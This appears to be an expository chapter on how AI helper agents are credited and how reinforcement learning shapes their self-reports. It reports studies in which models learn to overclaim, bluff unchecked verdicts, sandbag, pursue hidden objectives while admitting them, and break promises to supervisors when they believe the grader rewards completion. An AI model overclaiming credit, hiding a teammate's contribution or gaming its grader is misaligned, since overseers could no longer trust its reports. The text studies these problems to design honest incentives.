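The term in brackets corrects for chance differences between the tested jobs and the full set. If B's claims average 8 overall and 8.2 on the tested jobs, those jobs were probably slightly better than usual. If the average test result is 4.1, the correction lowers the estimate to 3.9. Adding 5 to every claim would raise both of B's averages by 5 and leave the estimate unchanged. Because the tested jobs are a random sample of all the jobs, B can't change its expected payment by changing its reports. This no longer holds if B learns which jobs are in the sample before it makes its claims, since it can then be honest about those 25 and exaggerate the other 375.

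Reports are still useful because they make the estimate more precise. Suppose B's true contributions vary between jobs with a standard deviation of 3, and its exaggeration with a standard deviation of 1. If the tests are exact, 25 of them alone give a standard error of 0.6. Adding B's reports lowers it to 0.2, which would take 225 tests without them.

Claims that barely follow the truth, like those in the sliding-puzzle experiment, would only add noise. The designer can avoid this by multiplying the term in brackets by a number that reflects how closely claims and test results move together. If they are unrelated, the number is close to zero and the estimate depends on the tests alone. As with impartial division, B has no reason to be careful about reports that can't change its expected pay. But here the designer can check claims against test results, and can add a small bonus that shrinks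 as the squared difference between them grows.

Experiments that withhold help can correct reports only crudely, since they give just an average. B claimed 700 payments per 1,000 reminders and caused 50, so the company could pay for one fourteenth of what B claims in later months. B could then gain by claiming more, or by concentrating on customers who always pay, so the company would have to repeat the test from time to time, as well as when conditions change. It also couldn't safely use another company's figure. A correction based on eBay's results would have given almost no credit to the ads that brought Edmunds much of its traffic.

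## When the helpers are trained on the credit they receive

A few tests can be used to correct a helper's claims only while the helper keeps making claims in the same way. An agent built on a language model may change how it makes claims, because its developers can keep training it. In *reinforcement learning*, the agent attempts a task many times, a *grader* (a program or another model) scores each attempt, and training adjusts the agent so that it makes high-scoring attempts more often. If the score includes credit that depends on what the agent reports, training changes how the agent reports its work as well as how it does the work.

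### Which reports training favors

A common form of this training compares several attempts at the same task and strengthens those that score above the group's average. Suppose A, B and C contributed 6, 4 and 2, and the designer divides 12 units in proportion to their claims. A and C claim honestly. B makes four attempts in which it does the same work but reports it differently:

| B's claim | Credit | Compared with the average of 4.9 | Effect of training |
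|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.4 | −2.5 | Much rarer |
| 4 (true) | 4 | −0.9 | Rarer |
| 8 | 6 | +1.1 | More common |
| 12 | 7.2 | +2.3 | Much more common |

The honest claim scores below average, so B makes it less often. Once most of B's claims are 12, a claim of 8 falls below average too. The same happens to A and C, and all three end up claiming the maximum the designer allows.

This can happen even if B doesn't want credit or know that 12 is false. The update depends only on the score, so it strengthens an honest overestimate as much as a lie. Among B's honest errors, training reinforces the ones that raise its score. Training can also increase concealment, if B sometimes forgets to mention C and gets more credit when it forgets.

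Overclaiming also competes with doing more work as a way to raise reward. If B does one more unit of work and truthfully claims 5, the gain is 13 and B gets 5. If B claims 5 without doing the extra work, it gets 4.62. B can therefore get more than 60% of the extra reward by changing only its claim, which is probably easier to learn than doing better work.

Under an impartial rule, B's credit does not depend on what it reports about A and C, so on average training does not push those reports in any direction. The reports can still drift, because B's credit varies with what the others report, and in a small sample a careless report may coincide with high credit by chance. The credit rule does not correct this drift, so accuracy has to be rewarded separately.

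Impartiality can also fail if one model plays all three helpers and the designer trains it on their total credit. The three-helper rule awards the full 12 only when the reports are consistent. Reporting that everyone contributed equally is always consistent, so training would reinforce that answer as much as the true one.

### When an unchecked claim always pays

Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, studied what training does when a model can choose between a verdict that nobody checks and one that must pass a check. In one task the model reads a short program. If it answers that the program is correct, it always earns $b$. If it answers that the program has a bug, it must supply an input that exposes the bug, and it earns $r$ only if the input works. Calling a faulty program correct is then a bluff. If the model's inputs work with probability $p$, honesty earns $pr$ on average,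 and it should survive training when

$$\frac{pr}{b} > 1.$$

Suppose B can either claim 4 units with a log attached, which the designer accepts 70% of the time, or make a vague claim that always earns 3 units. The documented claim earns 2.8 units on average, so training should favor the vague one.

The threshold worked well in seven conditions, which included logic problems, two code models and school mathematics with "I don't know" as the unchecked answer. Honesty had not collapsed at the end of any run with a ratio above 1. Just below 1, the result depended on whether the model could improve before honesty collapsed. With a real checker, honest answers become valid more often during training, which raises $p$. At a ratio of 0.95 in one logic task, honesty fell at first in all four runs, then recovered to between 68% and 85%. In four control runs, honest answers were rewarded by a lottery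 with the same average reward at the start, and honesty collapsed in all four. B would face a similar problem if it had to learn to keep better logs before it stopped attaching them.

Rewarding the checked verdict too heavily also did harm. At a ratio of 3, both code models labeled about half of the correct programs as faulty. Heavily rewarding helpers for exposing a teammate's overclaims might likewise train them to accuse honest teammates.

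In one of the logic tasks, Bottman and Oblomkov also used a *linear probe*, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity. The probe could still recover the right answer after honesty had collapsed, so training had changed what the model reported without erasing the information.

### A separate reward for honesty

In OpenAI's December 2025 paper on confessions, Joglekar and colleagues separate the reward for a report from the reward for the work. After answering, the model writes a confession that lists what a good answer should have achieved, whether its answer achieved it, and any doubts or conflicts. The grader rewards the confession only for honesty, so a model that cheated on the task can admit it and earn that reward without losing its reward for the task.

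The confession grader can be fooled too, but Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* that honesty is usually the easier way to earn the confession reward. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of solving a programming problem and a 50% chance of tricking the tests, so tricking them earns more reward on average. Even if the model could also trick the confession grader half the time, an honest confession would earn more reward as long as the grader accepted it more than half the time. That should be easy, because the model can show exactly how it cheated.

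One test of this used a deliberately weak grader. The model had to write sentences of prescribed lengths, and the grader was bad at counting. The model learned to write "(12)" after a sentence that didn't have 12 words, and the grader got worse at spotting failures. The same grader scored the confessions, yet their accuracy rose to nearly 100%.

In a newer training run, Barak and colleagues compared the model's confessions before and after training, using several kinds of misbehavior that the training hadn't targeted. Training made the model more likely to say plainly that it had failed an objective by misbehaving. When the model hadn't misbehaved, training made little difference because the untrained model was already mostly right. On one test, for *sandbagging* (deliberately performing badly), the confessions seemed to get worse. Most of these failures were borderline: the model admitted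 giving wrong answers but didn't say that it was trying to avoid a high score.

The method suits some credit claims better than others. "Did you run the tests last night?" resembles the questions the method worked on, because B can easily give a truthful no and a log can confirm it. "How much of the gain was due to you?" is harder, since B may not know. Barak and colleagues found that models were more likely to miss a failure caused by real confusion than an intentional one. An honesty reward can therefore remove a reason to lie and still leave honest errors.

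The designer must also ignore the confession when assigning credit. Suppose B claimed 12 and received 7.2. If admitting the truth would lower its credit by 3.2, the honesty reward would have to exceed 3.2. With money, letting B keep the 3.2 would leave A and C short. In training, a reward is only a number, so the designer can add to B's without taking from the others. Budget balance, which rules out many schemes for dividing money, no longer matters.

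The designer could even give every helper the whole gain of 12. Each would then have the right incentive to work, without any need for claims. Developers still compute individual credit partly because a shared reward is noisy. In their nine-agent experiment, Ben-Gal and Tong found that training could take larger steps with a contribution signal, at twice the learning rate possible with a shared reward.

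Direct training on examples of honesty can also carry over to new situations. Li, Phuong and Tan (2025), in *Spilling the Beans*, trained GPT-4.1 on 770 short exchanges in which the assistant answers a factual question, sometimes wrongly, and then says truthfully whether its answer was right. They then gave the model long tasks with a hidden objective and an instruction to keep it secret. In one task, for instance, it had to book flights only on one expensive airline. When asked directly, the original model always denied having such an objective. The trained model nearly always admitted it, and it made false admissions at most 1% of the time. (On a scale that combines missed cases and false alarms, the scores were 0 and 0.98.)

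Li and colleagues found no significant drop in how often the model carried out its hidden objective, so it had learned to admit the behavior without giving it up. Its admissions also reflected what it had been told to do, whether or not it had succeeded. Credit claims are about what an agent achieved, so this is only indirect evidence that such training would help.

Training a model to report on its work might also damage that work. *Split Personality Training* (2026) trains the honest reporting into an adapter, a small set of extra weights that is switched off while the model does its main task, so this training can't change how the model does that task.

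Rewarding B only for honesty can create a different problem, because B could do no work and truthfully claim 0 credit. In *Confidence Before Answering* (2026), researchers first trained a model to answer correctly and then rewarded it only for the accuracy of its stated confidence. It learned to refuse questions or give trivial answers, which made its confidence easy to get right. The researchers' remedy was to train for correct answers and accurate confidence together.

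### Peer prediction between language models

The confession grader needs evidence in the record, such as a log or a cheating program. When there is none, peer prediction can reward a report by comparing it with others. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, adapted the idea to language models. Several participants answer the same question, and a separate model, the *expert*, makes predictions. To score participant A against participant C:

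1. The expert estimates the probability of C's answer.
2. The expert reads A's answer and estimates the probability again.
3. A earns the logarithm of the second probability minus the logarithm of the first.

Suppose A and C each describe B's work. A earns 0.69 if its description raises the probability of C's description from 0.2 to 0.4, and loses 0.69 if it lowers that probability to 0.1. A's total is the sum of these scores over every other participant and every expert.

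Simpler forms of peer prediction reward witnesses more for always saying "good" than for being honest. Here, an uninformative answer that everyone gives earns nothing, because the expert can predict it just as well without help. If all agents share the same beliefs about how the answers are related, honesty is an equilibrium, and no other equilibrium gives any agent more reward on average.

Models with different training may not share beliefs. A second theorem covers this case, provided that all agents' beliefs come at random from one population. Let $n$ be the number of participants and $m$ the number of experts. With probability at least $1-\delta$, no agent can expect to gain more than $\epsilon$ by departing from honesty alone if

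$$\min(m, n) \geq 16\,\frac{K}{\epsilon}\,\ln\left(\frac{a}{\delta} + \frac{K}{\epsilon}\right).$$

Here $a$ is the number of possible answers, and $K$ is the sum of a limit on how strongly one answer can bear on another and a limit on how far two agents' probabilities for an answer can differ. Many agents are needed because a lie tailored to one expert's beliefs gains little when a large and varied group does the scoring.

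The theorem's guarantee requires far more people than a small team has. If $K$ is 2, $\epsilon$ is 0.1, $\delta$ is 0.05 and there are four possible answers, it requires about 1,470 participants and as many experts. For free text of up to about 1,000 characters, the same values give more than 1.5 million. The method may still work with smaller groups, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it, so the evidence for using the method in practice has to come from the experiments.

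Qiu and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on 50,000 deceptive answers, then tried to repair it with 120,000 pairs of answers, one in each pair with a high peer prediction score and the other with a low one. This restored most of the lost accuracy, even though the expert used for scoring was about a sixtieth of the model's size. Repair worked less well when a model judged the answers directly, even when that judge was 50 times as large as the expert.

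In tests of whether scores could distinguish honest answers from deceptive ones, direct judges did worse than random guessing against models 5 to 20 times their size. Peer prediction still worked when the participants were more than 100 times the size of the expert. Qiu and colleagues suggest that a weak expert relies more on what it reads because it can't find the answer by itself, so the author of a misleading answer is penalized more heavily.

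Results varied considerably by model and subject. The honest version of a model scored higher than the deceptive version on 44% to 81% of questions. Scores and accuracy were strongly correlated across areas of mathematics (0.80), but the correlation was close to zero in the humanities and negative for general knowledge (−0.56). Judging who contributed what to a project may have more in common with the humanities and general knowledge than with mathematics.

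The theorems also cover only agents who lie alone, but in a team of three, two helpers who agree on a false story are a majority. In one test with four participants and a 7-billion-parameter expert, deceivers scored higher than honest participants once they made up half the group. With a much smaller expert, honest participants still did better when two of the four were deceivers, and the results were mixed when three were.

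### Copies as witnesses

Teams of agents often consist of several copies of one model, so a misunderstanding in one is likely to be present in all. Suppose A and C are asked about a false claim by B, and each wrongly accepts such claims with probability $p$. If $\rho$ is the correlation between their errors, both accept the claim with probability

$$p^2 + \rho\,p(1-p).$$

If each of two witnesses accepts a false claim with probability $p = 0.2$, both accept it 4% of the time when their errors are independent. If they always make the same mistakes, both accept it 20% of the time, so the second witness gives no extra protection against false claims.

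Using models from different developers helps only a little. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, had 15 models judge the same claims and used probes to read their internal activity. With one type of probe, pairing different model families reduced the error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, that share rose slightly. In the formula, too, lowering $\rho$ from 0.36 to 0.26 at $p = 0.2$ reduces joint errors only from 9.8% to 8.2%, while halving each witness's error rate would reduce them far more.

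Larger panels don't solve the problem either. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, compared nine models from seven families with the majority opinion of 100 people on questions about how two sentences are related. If $k$ judges have an average error correlation of $\bar{\phi}$, they carry about as much information as

$$\frac{k}{1+(k-1)\bar{\phi}}$$

independent ones. The average correlation was 0.391, so nine judges were worth 2.2, and no number of similar judges would be worth more than 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were right 91% of the time, although nine independent judges of that quality would almost never be unanimously wrong. Better ways of combining the votes closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and what independent judges would have achieved.

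These judges included several older models, but newer ones aren't necessarily more independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that two models gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time when both were wrong, and that more accurate models agreed on errors more often.

Peer prediction also rewards witnesses for shared errors, so training on that reward strengthens any misreading A and C share. Deliberate lies are also a concern because copies can coordinate without direct contact. Tan, Olhava and colleagues (2026), in *More than Independent*, found that such coordination was more common in larger groups and less common in groups that mixed two models.

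A designer can catch some shared errors by asking each question both ways. If A and C agree that B did more than D, and later agree that D did more than B, the designer can tell without checking the facts that they share an error. Gorbett and colleagues use this to calculate a minimum rate of shared error. But witnesses who are consistently wrong pass the test, so the designer still needs to check some claims against logs or replayed tasks.

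### Do models respond to their share?

Credit can affect a model before any further training, if the model knows the rule and acts on it. Malenfant tested this in a game for two agents. Each must choose among options, one of which is secretly unsafe. An agent can find out its partner's unsafe option and post a warning, but this costs $k$ and means giving up a safe reward of 0.35. In the main test the partner follows a script, so that the team succeeds if the agent looks and fails if it doesn't. Success is worth 1 in total, of which the agent gets a share $\alpha$. A selfish agent should therefore help only if

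$$\alpha > 0.35 + k.$$

The two shares add up to 1, so both agents can meet this condition only if $k$ is below 0.15. But the team does better when both help if $k$ is below 0.30. When $k$ is between 0.15 and 0.30, no division of the reward makes both agents want to help, which is a small example of Holmström's theorem.

Three models began to help in most cases at close to the predicted share. Averaged over nine values of $k$, the difference was 0.013 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, 0.024 for Nvidia's Nemotron-3 Ultra and 0.030 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. Sol never helped when its share was just too small and always helped when it was just large enough.

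Other results fit the theory less well. Anthropic's Fable 5 helped in 98% of the cases where it lost more than it gained by helping, and Opus did so in 46%, although both calculated the payoffs correctly. In their written reasons, they sometimes acknowledged the loss and put the partner's safety first. Models in general may therefore not follow the theory as closely as Sol did, but Sol's results show that a designer can't count on goodwill to make up for a badly chosen share.

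The same study shows how rewarding the team's outcome can stop agents from helping each other. An automatic method rewrote the instructions for Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 to raise its score. Team success rose from 22% to 100%, but the share of cases in which agents looked up their partner's unsafe option fell from 51% to 0.3%. The new instructions relied on a pattern in the game, in which the option that looked best was always the unsafe one. When Malenfant changed that pattern, success fell to 12.5% in one version and to zero in another. A designer who took the perfect score as evidence that the agents were helping each other would have credited them with warnings they hadn't sent.

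### What the model thinks the grader wants

A model can also respond to what it believes about its grader, regardless of the rule the designer actually uses. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a study by the safety group Apollo Research and OpenAI, tested this on versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of one training run. The run was meant to improve the model's abilities and included no safety training. The researchers trained two copies of each version on invented documents. In one copy's documents, the grader rewards finishing tasks by any means, while the company's leaders want honesty. In the other copy's documents, these preferences are reversed.

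They then gave both copies a programming task that they could complete only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader was said to reward completion | Broke it when the grader was said to reward honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The late version was much more sensitive to what it believed the grader wanted. The same pattern appeared in a test about falsifying reports. The later versions also sided more with the grader against users and company leaders on harmless matters of coding style, but their behavior changed much less in conflicts that didn't involve the grader. This evidence comes from one training run. Højmark and colleagues note that the tasks were mostly short and that the documents might have changed the models in other ways.

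For credit claims, the 9% is as worrying as the 87%. A helper might report honestly in training because it expects the grader to check, then exaggerate once it believes that nobody checks or that large claims are rewarded. An impartial rule gives such a helper no reason to lie, but this protects the designer only if the helper believes the rule is impartial. It therefore makes sense to tell helpers how the rule works and to test whether their reports change with their beliefs about who is checking.

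### An experiment that is missing

No published experiment seems to have divided a reward among language-model helpers according to their own claims, trained them on their shares and measured how the claims changed. The self-scoring method from Li, Tian and colleagues comes close, but the agents' scores affect only a small part of the reward. In most other work the credit comes from a calculation. *Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame?* (2025), for instance, proposes training agents on Shapley values computed by replaying a task.

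A study by He and colleagues hints that individual incentives can hurt group performance even without false claims. Agents trained on individual success more than doubled their solo score by the fortieth training step, but groups of them did worse than groups of untrained agents.

Their task, the search for planted contradictions, would suit the missing experiment because the researchers can calculate each agent's true contribution. After each search, every agent would report what it and its teammates had contributed. Separate teams would train under different rules:

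| Rule for credit | What theory predicts for the reports |
|---|---|
| In proportion to each agent's own claim | Claims rise to the cap |
| Impartial division | No steady trend |
| Impartial division plus a bonus for accuracy on randomly tested tasks | Reports move toward the tested values |
| Random credit with the same average | No steady trend |

The main measurement would compare the agents' claims with their true contributions as training proceeds. If the claims add up to more than the true total, the agents are overclaiming. It is just as important to check whether agents that contributed more still claim more, because if every agent claims the maximum, the claims no longer show who contributed more. The researchers should also count how many of its teammates' findings each agent leaves out, and check whether the team finds fewer contradictions as its members learn to claim more.

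Bias may be present before training begins. Asking Okada and colleagues' questions about credit and blame before and after training would show whether training widens the gap between the two. *XYEval* (2026) describes a subtler form, in which coding agents given a user's misleading suggestion often presented it as their own idea ("I think…"). Counting such phrases would catch agents that claim a teammate's idea without giving a number for their own contribution.

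Probes could show whether an agent that overclaims still represents its actual contribution correctly, which would help distinguish a learned habit of exaggeration from confusion about who did what. The researchers could also repeat the test after changing what the agents believe about the grader, and compare teams of copies with mixed teams. They would need several runs of each kind, because small differences early in training could decide whether agents stayed honest near the threshold in Bottman and Oblomkov's experiments.
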